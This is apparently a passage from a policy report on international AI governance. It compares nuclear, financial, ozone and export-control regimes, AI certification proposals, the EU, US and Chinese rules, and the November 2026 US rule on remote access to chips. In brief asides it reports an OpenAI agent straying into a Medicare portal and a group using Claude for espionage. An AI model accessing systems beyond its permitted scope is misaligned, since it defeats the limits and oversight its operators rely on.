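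The efficiency figures are uncertain and describe general trends. The cost of a particular dangerous ability could fall more slowly than the table suggests, or much faster.

### What would chip inspections miss?

Copying a model takes almost no compute. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, whereas a plant's accounts would show the loss if someone stole 8 kg of plutonium. According to IFP, AI companies can't currently prevent well-resourced state hackers from stealing their models.

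Inspectors who count chips also learn little about how people use a finished model. The Chinese group that used Claude for espionage sent its requests to servers doing ordinary commercial work. Inspectors reading a power meter could not have distinguished those requests from a programmer's. They also could not have seen that OpenAI's agent had strayed into the Medicare portal. To see that, they would need records of what agents do, which are much more sensitive than electricity readings.

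Research ideas make the numbers in the table fall, and they spread through papers and through people who change jobs. A state could respect a limit on chips and still catch up by using better methods or by training on a foreign model's answers. IFP cites a US industry estimate that stopping such training would add about seven months to the American lead over China.

Finally, a small specialized model can be dangerous even if training it takes little compute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. A training run of that size would take 32 of the chips in the example 90 days. Thousands of universities and companies could do that, too many for any inspectorate to visit.

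### Which risks are like nuclear material and which are like biology?

Training frontier models is the part of AI that most resembles making nuclear material. It needs scarce chips and takes months, and only a few countries have suitable sites. Nuclear material accounting is a reasonable model for tracking the chips, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is a reasonable one for inspecting private data centres. Every country that buys large numbers of chips would have to report them, even if inspectors rarely visited.

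Misuse of open-weight models, stolen models or small biological models is much more like misuse of biology, because copies multiply, small groups can use them, and harmless work looks the same as harmful work. A universal treaty could still oblige every state to make such misuse a crime and help investigate it, as the Biological Weapons Convention obliges members to ban weapons work on their territory. But governments shouldn't expect inspectors to find most violations.

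Safety failures fit neither model well. When an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer's records are the best evidence of what it did. Counting chips only helps inspectors identify which companies to ask for those records.

A frontier model can also move from the nuclear category to the biological one, once someone publishes it, steals it or reproduces it cheaply. At that point it makes more sense to guard a later physical step. For example, someone who uses a model to design a virus still has to obtain its DNA. IFP wants a US law requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders, but if other countries don't require the same, an attacker can order from a company abroad.

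## Which small groups have set rules that others adopted?

The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties were open to every state from the start. Other international rules began with a handful of mostly rich governments, and some now apply almost everywhere. Supporters of an AI bloc can cite these successes, but other groups stopped growing or lost influence when an important member objected.

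### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with one short paragraph in a summit declaration (Trager 2026, *Foreign Affairs*). GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* describes the FATF's 16 original members as high-income countries with most of the world's major financial centres. The FATF now has 40 members, including China and India, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards.

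No treaty obliges them to keep that promise. The FATF relies on peer review, which works roughly like this:

1. Officials from other governments compare a country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations.
2. They visit the country and judge whether the laws work in practice, for example whether prosecutors convict money launderers and seize their profits.
3. Members of the FATF, or of a regional partner body, discuss the report and settle the ratings.
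4. A country with serious gaps gets about a year to close them. If it fails, the FATF may put it on the grey list and agree on a plan with deadlines.
5. A country that refuses to cooperate can end up on the blacklist. The FATF then asks governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to business with it.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, points out that grey-listing doesn't formally restrict any transactions. Banks do most of the enforcing. According to Trager, a bank that mishandles a risky client could face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars. If a bank earned $2 million a year from clients in a small grey-listed country, and checking them more carefully would cost $3 million, it would probably drop them all, even if nearly all of them were honest.

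### Does the grey list work?

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 for the International Monetary Fund. They used a statistical method to select which other influences, such as economic growth and interest rates, to control for. They estimated that inflows of foreign capital fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was put on the gray list. Their figures are quarterly, so a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter.

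The true effect may be smaller. Kida and Paetzold list several earlier studies that found little or no effect, including one of 38 tax havens. Another found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. In Kida and Paetzold's own data, inflows recovered after the initial drop, perhaps because investors had overreacted. Countries end up on the list because their institutions are weak, so investors may also be responding partly to that weakness.

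The FATF lists countries to improve their laws, not to reduce their capital flows. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws that met the FATF's standard on terrorist financing. She thinks pressure from banks and investors explains much of this. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a conference draft, doubt that markets are the reason. Governments might instead dislike public embarrassment, or their officials might learn from colleagues abroad.

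If embarrassment alone gets countries to adopt rules, an AI body could just publish a list of those that haven't. If it takes pressure from banks, an AI body would need a similar source of pressure, such as cloud companies that risk large fines for serving customers in badly regulated countries.

Critics also complain that many governments comply only on paper. The FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76 percent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012. But nearly all of them were still weak at getting banks and other businesses to prevent the crimes. An AI body would probably have the same problem, because a country can copy a law on model testing in a month but may need years to hire people who understand the tests.

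Critics also call the lists unfair. Between 2000 and 2017, 78 countries spent time on the grey list, most of them developing countries with no vote on the standards. The United States has never been on it, although reviewers in 2016 gave it the lowest possible rating for letting companies hide their real owners. Members can be listed too, as Turkey and South Africa each were for more than two years. Still, an AI body would put pressure on the wrong country if it listed Kenya for having no AI regulator but spared the United States.

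### Banking standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision began in 1974 as a meeting of central banks from about a dozen rich countries. Its best-known rule dates from the 1980s, when American regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) but feared that Japanese banks, which held less, would undercut them. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common standard and hinted that they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and the other members soon agreed, and the committee published its first accord in 1988. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

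AI developers describe a similar problem, but two governments could solve it for banks because every large international bank needed to do business in New York, London or both.

The first accord also shows how a flawed rule can spread. It required $8 of capital for every $100 a bank lent to a company, whether the company was sound or close to failure. Since riskier companies pay more interest, banks had a reason to lend to them. The committee has revised the rule several times, but members don't always adopt the changes. Its latest package was due to take effect in January 2023. By the end of 2025, the United States had not applied the final part, and Britain and the EU had postponed some or all of it.

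The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. The board coordinates the work of regulators but has no legal power over them. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 more through six regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026).

Mark Carney reportedly compared an AI forum with the board at the Évian lunch. Hemmadi (2026), in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*, attributes this account to Chris Lehane of OpenAI, which had just proposed the forum. Carney's office did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Next Web, but the account is believable given his history with the board and his AI minister's later plan for a similar body.

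The comparison has another weakness besides China's seat on the Financial Stability Board. The board's members come from central banks and ministries that already supervise banks and can demand their records, so they can carry out the standards they agree on. Most countries have no comparable regulator for AI developers, so few members of an AI board could do the same.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, though not for AI developers, and "strongly encouraged" the firms' boards and managers to consult them. It published its report in October. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that by then the board had withdrawn advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and was warning that AI agents do not reason like people. States could hardly have amended a treaty that quickly.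 But a bank that ignores the practices breaks no law unless its own regulator makes them compulsory.

### The Montreal Protocol

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. By 2009 every member of the UN had joined the protocol.

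Several features helped it grow:

- **A minimum size.** The treaty took effect only after at least 11 ratifications by states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. A founder didn't have to worry about cutting back almost alone.
- **Trade limits.** Members stopped buying the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and selling to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the limits by showing that it followed the rules anyway.
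- **Time and money.** Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years. China and India held out for financial help, and both joined soon after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund. It has since paid out several billion dollars.
- **Substitutes.** Chemical companies could make replacements. DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would phase them out.

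The trade limits are a real-world example of the members-only benefit in the 20-state model. They hurt non-members more as more countries joined, because non-members had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell refrigerators. Members probably rarely had to use the limits, since most countries joined first.

But the ozone problem was unusually easy. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1,360 billion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. With benefits about 65 times the costs, the US government needed little persuading. Restraint on frontier AI looks much less attractive to Washington, which expects that it would lose ground to China and can't measure the deaths that restraint would prevent.

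Cheating was also fairly easy to detect by sampling the air, a method that can't reveal an undeclared AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

AI has no direct equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs either. A less dangerous refrigerant cools food about as well as a CFC, but a model that can't find software vulnerabilities is worse at repairing them. The closest match would be a model with strong safeguards that costs little more and refuses few honest requests. If developers could build one with safeguards that were reliably hard to get around, governments would give up much less by banning models without them.

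### Export-control groups

Export-control groups also start with a few states, but they aim mainly to keep technology away from others. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to decide what the Soviet bloc could buy. Any member could veto a sensitive sale by another. Companies still evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling ship propellers, which American officials believed made Soviet submarines quieter.

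CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia. It publishes lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each government decides for itself what to sell. Changing the lists requires consensus. After invading Ukraine, Russia used that rule to block many updates. In 2024 the United States and several partners therefore adopted matching national controls on some chipmaking and quantum technology outside the arrangement.

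The Nuclear Suppliers Group had a better start, because it included rivals. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven suppliers, among them the United States and the Soviet Union, then agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports. The group now has 48 members, including China. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) explain in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that members of such groups agree not to make a sale another member has refused, which stops buyers from shopping around.

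The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls worked imperfectly. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and it bought parts from companies in several countries, including some of the group's members. India resented the controls and built much of its own nuclear industry, but later brought its export laws into line with the group's rules. In 2008 the members exempted India from the condition that buyers accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. Since 2016 China has blocked India's bid for membership, arguing that members should belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

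India's exemption shows how a group can waive its rules for a large market. The United States wanted India as a partner and suppliers wanted to sell it reactors, so India got the main benefit of the NPT without joining it. Pakistan then asked for similar treatment and did not get it. A chip coalition would face the same temptation to exempt any big customer that failed to meet its standards.

### A tax deal that lost its largest member

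In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay a tax rate of at least 15 percent. The OECD designed the agreement so that countries would gain little by staying out. If a company paid 10 percent on profits of $100 million in its home country, other countries where it operated could collect the missing $5 million unless the home country collected it first.

Many countries still charge the tax, so IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* slightly overstates the damage when it says that the effort unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2025. But Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, and in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the main cross-border parts of the rules. The automatic penalty might have worked against Ireland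 or Singapore, but other governments chose to give way to the United States.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues borrow from the FATF and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. The American aviation regulator, for example, checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short. The 2023 proposal would treat AI in much the same way:

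1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI. One suggestion is to require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold a hundred times lower than California's.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the companies.
3. A new International AI Organization checks whether the country has adequate laws and can enforce them. It certifies the country, not individual companies or models.
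4. Certified countries refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips and models.
5. After a transition period, a country has to apply these trade limits to keep its own certificate.

Punishing a violator usually hurts the country that does it, so each government would rather leave the job to another. The fifth step is the cleverest because it counters this incentive. Under it, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own access to certified markets.

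The same rule could make the group fragile, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a country sells AI services worth $6 billion a year to certified countries and could sell another $3 billion to uncertified ones. Staying certified costs it $3 billion in sales and leaving would cost it $6 billion, so it stays. If a certified country that buys $2 billion of those services then leaves the group, staying would cost the seller $5 billion and leaving would cost it $4 billion, so it does better by leaving too. Its departure may lead another country to leave for the same reason.

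Countries with frontier developers would benefit from leaving inspections to national regulators, because foreign officials would not see the companies' secrets. A small country could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf. But a government that wanted its companies to win a race could pass an excellent law and tell its regulator to inspect leniently. The FATF's experience with countries that complied only on paper suggests this would be common.

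The import ban would also be hard to apply because, as the team concedes, software is harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they can't tell whether a programmer in Germany used an uncertified Chinese model to write part of a car's software. The ban would probably work best for services that a foreign company sells openly, and worst for open-weight models.

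### What has become of the idea?

No government has created the organization. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that by March 2024 the search for a single global AI institution had faded and many people expected overlapping bodies instead. Researchers kept discussing certification, and the 2025 review *International Agreements on AI Safety* included it.

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure. She once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and now runs Integria AI, so she knows the system well but isn't a neutral judge of it. She wants expert panels to assess results rather than prescribe technical methods that soon go out of date. In her view, an understanding between the United States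 and China is essential, but only a wider coalition such as the G20 could make restraint last.

The G20 has so far shown little interest in making market access conditional on safety. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a joint statement in September covering growth-friendly policy, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains.

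Trager returned to the proposal in his *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December. He thinks governments could set up an AI standards body within months, through a summit declaration like the one that created the FATF. Its standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations and allow AI to improve itself only under strict supervision. Officials could check much of this by reading each country's published laws. The body could also learn about compliance from companies that rent out computing power and from information leading developers share. He expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do.

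His speed estimate is reasonable for the founding declaration, since ten governments could announce an AI body in a few months. But they would still have to agree on which models are too dangerous. The FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, but it already had members, staff and a decade of practice.

### Would an AI group grow?

The older groups grew when outsiders wanted something from the members, could afford the price of joining and had nowhere else to get it.

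| Group | What outsiders risked losing | Cost of joining | Could they get it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Easy access to dollar banking | New laws and supervision | Not on the same scale |
| Basel Committee | Business in New York and London | More capital for banks | Hardly |
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs and export markets | Low, with time and aid | Less and less |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Reactors and fuel | Inspections of all nuclear sites | Sometimes, from smugglers |

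A small group setting AI rules can offer outsiders advanced chips or early access to a strong model for cyberdefence. Countries without frontier developers can also set conditions for entry to their own markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to admit only AI companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits.

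That would put more pressure on American developers than on Chinese ones. An American company that earned $10 billion a year in those markets would spend $500 million on audits to stay there. A Chinese company that gives its best models away would lose little revenue if the same countries shut it out. The American government might retaliate on its companies' behalf, as it threatened to do over the minimum tax. The plan is most likely to work if it requires tests that American developers already run or publicly support.

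Most countries could meet the entry standard easily, but the two that matter most would find it hard. A country with no frontier developer could adopt a licensing law at little cost, particularly if the group paid for training. Founders would still have to let newcomers help write the rules. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* notes that GPAI, now with 46 members, is nominally open but requires new members to endorse OECD principles that many of them had no part in drafting.

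Chatham House thinks enforceable agreements are politically untenable at present for the two leading countries, the United States and China. The US government prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and the Chinese government can't accept outsiders inspecting confidential model weights and training methods. Certification avoids much of the Chinese objection, because a Chinese regulator would do the inspecting. It only slightly weakens the American objection, since Congress or the president would still have to regulate companies they have mostly left alone. Relying on national regulators therefore makes the standard easier to meet but also makes compliance easier to fake, except with rules that can't be broken secretly, such as a ban on open-weight releases.

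The condition AI meets least well is the lack of a rival supplier. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Perfil, private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. But those figures leave out state spending, and the gap in notable models was much smaller, with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Chinese models also often cost far less. A country that the American side refused to certify could use them instead, whereas a country that lost its dollar banking had no Chinese substitute of similar size.

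The group has more leverage over chips than over models. Trager lists suppliers that could refuse to sell to uncertified countries: the Netherlands for chipmaking machines, Germany for optics, South Korea for memory, and Japan and Taiwan for materials. But cutting a country off for a long time encourages it to develop substitutes, as happened in India's nuclear industry. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that within a year of tighter American chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making fairly advanced phone chips for Huawei. Making a phone chip is much easier than making enough AI chips for a frontier training run, so SMIC's progress shows that the controls have gaps, but not that they have failed.

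If China joined, most of the rival-supplier problem would disappear. Trager hopes that China's trading partners can bring it in, but many of them would have to give up cheap Chinese models before China joined. Banks and governments didn't have to give up anything similar when the FATF began in 1989, because the main financial centres were already members.

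## What happens when rival blocs keep different rules?

The European Union, the United States and China each write their own AI rules, and a frontier developer that sells in all three places has to follow all of them.

### Three sets of rules

The table compares their main duties in early December 2026. Most entries in the American column come from California because the federal government requires very little.

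| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers must test the most capable models for serious risks | California: publish a safety plan and summaries of risk tests | Security assessment before a public launch |
| Incident reports | To the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 4 hours for larger network security incidents |
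| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: $1 million per violation | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law |
| State access | Officials can demand documents and test the model | Federal: voluntary, up to 30 days before release | Officials can demand details of training data and algorithms |

A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, but only $1 million per violation in California. The EU also covers more models. It presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's law starts at 10²⁶.

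The EU has postponed its AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Those duties concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay doesn't change anything in the table.

In Washington, a June executive order set up the voluntary 30-day access and expressly ruled out mandatory licences. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't specify what officials should look for during those 30 days. According to AP, the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is also voluntary. New York's frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has worked with California on a common definition of an AI incident.

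China's security assessment deals largely with banned content, and the 2023 rules that require it apply to services offered to the public in China. Those rules don't clearly cover a Chinese developer that publishes an open-weight model for users abroad.

None of the three systems would clearly have required OpenAI to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. In California, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The EU's duties mainly concern models on the European market, and OpenAI's agent was internal.

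### Do companies move to lighter rules?

The best evidence that AI work moves to escape rules comes from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented foreign chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models, equal to about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. These figures are rough, and in April ChinaTalk used an older method that put the overall share at more than a third.

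The demand changed where companies built data centres. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that Chinese customers helped drive Southeast Asia's data centre boom.

A developer has much less reason to move abroad to avoid a safety test than to avoid a chip ban. A test usually costs a small fraction of a training run, whereas a company without chips can't train at all. The evidence on safety rules is thin, and most of it concerns delayed releases. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because the rules there were unpredictable, though its main dispute was about using Europeans' data for training. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its training abroad to avoid a safety law.

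Customers can move more easily than developers can. Tanner and colleagues summarize a July discussion in which participants said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford. A safety rule that made American models much more expensive could have the same effect.

### The chip rule of 16 November

The US Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. It took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two new licence requirements.

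The first rule applies worldwide and requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that companies based in China or another restricted country have access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and North Korea.

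Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a 90-day training run, about a fortieth of California's threshold.

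An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between linked sites or renting through an intermediary. It also needs permission if it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after the chips arrive. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

The second requirement covers advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Washington thinks chips sent to these five countries are especially likely to end up in the wrong hands. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the transaction appears in monthly reports to Commerce. For a data centre in Brazil, the two requirements combine like this:

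| Owner of the data centre | Chinese companies rent 700 H100s | Chinese companies rent 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| American | Monthly reports | Monthly reports and a data-centre licence |
| Brazilian | Country licence | Country licence and a data-centre licence |

Systems that only recommend products or content are also exempt from the data-centre licence, provided that someone files the details with Commerce. ChinaTalk notes a larger gap in the rule, which doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

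The rule replaced a broader one from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the earlier rule to wartime rationing because that rule sorted countries into three groups and capped chip sales to the middle one.

Belonging to an American-led group didn't protect countries from the new rule. Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates had signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States the day before. Singapore is one of the five listed countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the Emirates face a separate licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies, and that Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

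China objected the next day. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as promising countermeasures if the United States persists. The paper's *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes the foreign ministry as calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". But The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry also asked for talks. The two presidents were about to meet, and a trade truce was due to expire in January.

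ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, while critics accused Commerce of stalling on chip smuggling.

### When one government forbids what another requires

The June order against Anthropic could have left the company unable to comply with both US and EU rules. US export rules count foreign governments as foreign persons, so Anthropic would have needed the US government's permission to let EU officials test Claude Fable 5 during the 18 days the order was in force.

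No clash occurred, because the EU could not fine developers of such models until August. If Washington issued a similar order now, a developer might have to choose between breaking American export law and paying a European fine for refusing access. A milder version of this problem arose when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Chinese secrecy rules could also block a foreign regulator from getting data. The Data Security Law bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or enforcement agencies without official approval. If the EU's AI Office asked a Chinese developer for its test records, the developer might need Beijing's approval first. There is no public record of such a dispute yet.

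The closest precedent comes from product testing. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that in August China banned all dealings with Compliance Testing, an American company, because it had assisted a US regulator. China also suspended some factory inspections by American certification bodies. An AI evaluator that shared its findings with Washington might similarly lose access to Chinese developers. So if the two countries want a common evaluator, they should first agree on what it may tell each government.

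The November rule creates a similar risk for data centres. An operator has to find out whether Chinese owners control its customers and may have to turn some away. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue organizations that carry out foreign measures against them. An operator with business in China could therefore face a lawsuit for following the US rule.

The November rule also removed a possible conflict by abolishing the 2025 licence requirement for exporting the trained parameters of certain advanced models. The requirement might have stopped a developer from giving those parameters to a foreign regulator.

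### Does exclusion create rivals?

Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* expect that a halt in shipments of older Nvidia chips would speed up China's move to domestic ones. They say Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle much of the work of running trained models. The chipmaker SMIC increased its monthly capacity by about 10 percent in the year to September, though this figure also includes simple chips.

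But the same article says that China lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, and one analyst expects the gap with the best American models to "persist for quite some time". State media have a strong reason to play down the effect of American controls, so this admission deserves more weight than the claims of progress. China is probably close to having substitutes for running models, but further from having them for training the best ones.

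The November rule might hold China back by about four to seven months, assuming it ended all foreign rentals and the rest of China's supply doubled every year. If China lost a fifth of its compute, the remainder would have to grow by 25 percent to make up the loss, which would take about four months. If it lost a third of its best training compute, the remainder would have to grow by 50 percent, which would take about seven. ChinaTalk estimates a delay of six months.

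Nobody can say how much the controls have sped up China's chip development. The Chinese government already wanted to replace American technology before 2022 and would have paid for some of this work anyway. But the controls did give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

### Choosing a convenient forum

Governments also pick the forum that offers what they want. Before the first UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, the organizers asked governments, companies and other groups for their priorities. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (training, infrastructure and skilled staff) first, while most of the others put safety first. A government that puts capacity-building first can find WAICO attractive even if it never writes a safety rule.

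Some governments join both sides. Kazakhstan was a founding member of WAICO and has also signed the Pax Silica declaration. The State Department objects to this in a draft letter, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) covers in more detail. According to the letter, joining Pax Silica is a commitment that rules out "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter never mentions China, so its wording could also cover middle powers that only wanted to buy computing power together. Reuters could not find out whether the department would send the letter.

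Kazakhstan's membership in both groups does little harm to safety for now, because neither group requires its members to test models or report incidents. That would change if one group adopted demanding rules and its members could claim to meet them by citing the other group's weaker rules.

### Indonesia and Brazil between two suppliers

Indonesia and Brazil are examples of how this rivalry affects countries that need foreign chips. Both helped found WAICO in July, according to Xinhua and Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. In November, both were on the American list of five.

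There is no good evidence that the first event caused the second, since Singapore is on the list despite its close ties to Washington. In Brazil's case, American officials pointed to the rapid growth of data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). They did not accuse Brazil of deliberately sending chips to China.

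Indonesia is more directly connected to the smuggling allegations. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) reports that the FBI asked Indonesian police to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with a local subsidiary. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Indonesia imported $3.3 billion of semiconductors in the first seven months of 2026 and depends on American designs for its AI chips.

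Each country has roughly four choices:

1. **Apply for licences and tighten its own controls.** Washington will consider how well a country controls exports and how closely it cooperates. Malaysia has gone furthest in this direction. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, its second finance minister says "We will comply", and the government has promised to tell data centres not to serve blacklisted companies. The drawbacks are delay and the loss of some Chinese customers.
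2. **Rent from American cloud companies.** Their local data centres don't need the country licence, so this is probably the quickest way to get computing power. But Brazil's software association complains that local companies will compete on unequal terms, and universities that want their own chips would still need permission. Washington could also interrupt the service, as it did with Claude Fable 5.
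3. **Buy Chinese equipment.** This would reduce dependence on the United States, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. In Brazil it could also backfire, because Huawei's presence helped to put the country on the list.
4. **Negotiate or object.** Governments and companies can comment on the rule until mid-January. Brazil has set up a task force and hasn't ruled out a formal challenge, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. Its officials recognize, however, that Washington controls most of the supply.

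A country can combine these choices, and Indonesia and Brazil have both so far avoided picking a side. The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026) quotes Indonesia's digital minister calling the country "a friend of the US" and nonaligned. Brazil has economic reasons to stay on good terms with both powers. Antonelli's *Entre Washington e Pequim* (2026) notes that China has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009, while the United States remains an important investor and source of technology.

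Some projects will force a decision anyway. Brazil is building a data centre complex at Pecém linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Exame explains that systems that only suggest products or content can qualify for the exemption, but generative AI can't. The complex could need different permissions depending on what ByteDance runs there.

Countries that refuse to cooperate could face trade penalties. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says Commerce may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or further licence requirements. WAICO offers its members little protection against this because it has promised them training but not a supply of chips.

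The published criteria for the country licence don't cover AI model testing, so Brazil, for example, could meet them all without making any model safer. A country will accept only so many conditions in return for chips, and the United States is using that bargaining power to keep the chips from reaching China. If it also wants other countries to report AI incidents, it may have to offer more or drop one of its existing demands.

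### What middle powers could do together

The four Southeast Asian countries on the list could negotiate together. A researcher quoted in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* wants Indonesia to collect data on who imports AI chips and which data centres use them, and the article also recommends that Indonesia coordinate with its neighbours. If Malaysia checked data centre customers strictly and Thailand didn't, some business would move to Thailand until the US noticed. A common standard would remove the incentive to move and might make licences easier to get. Malaysia has the most at stake. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that in the worst case the American curbs would reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

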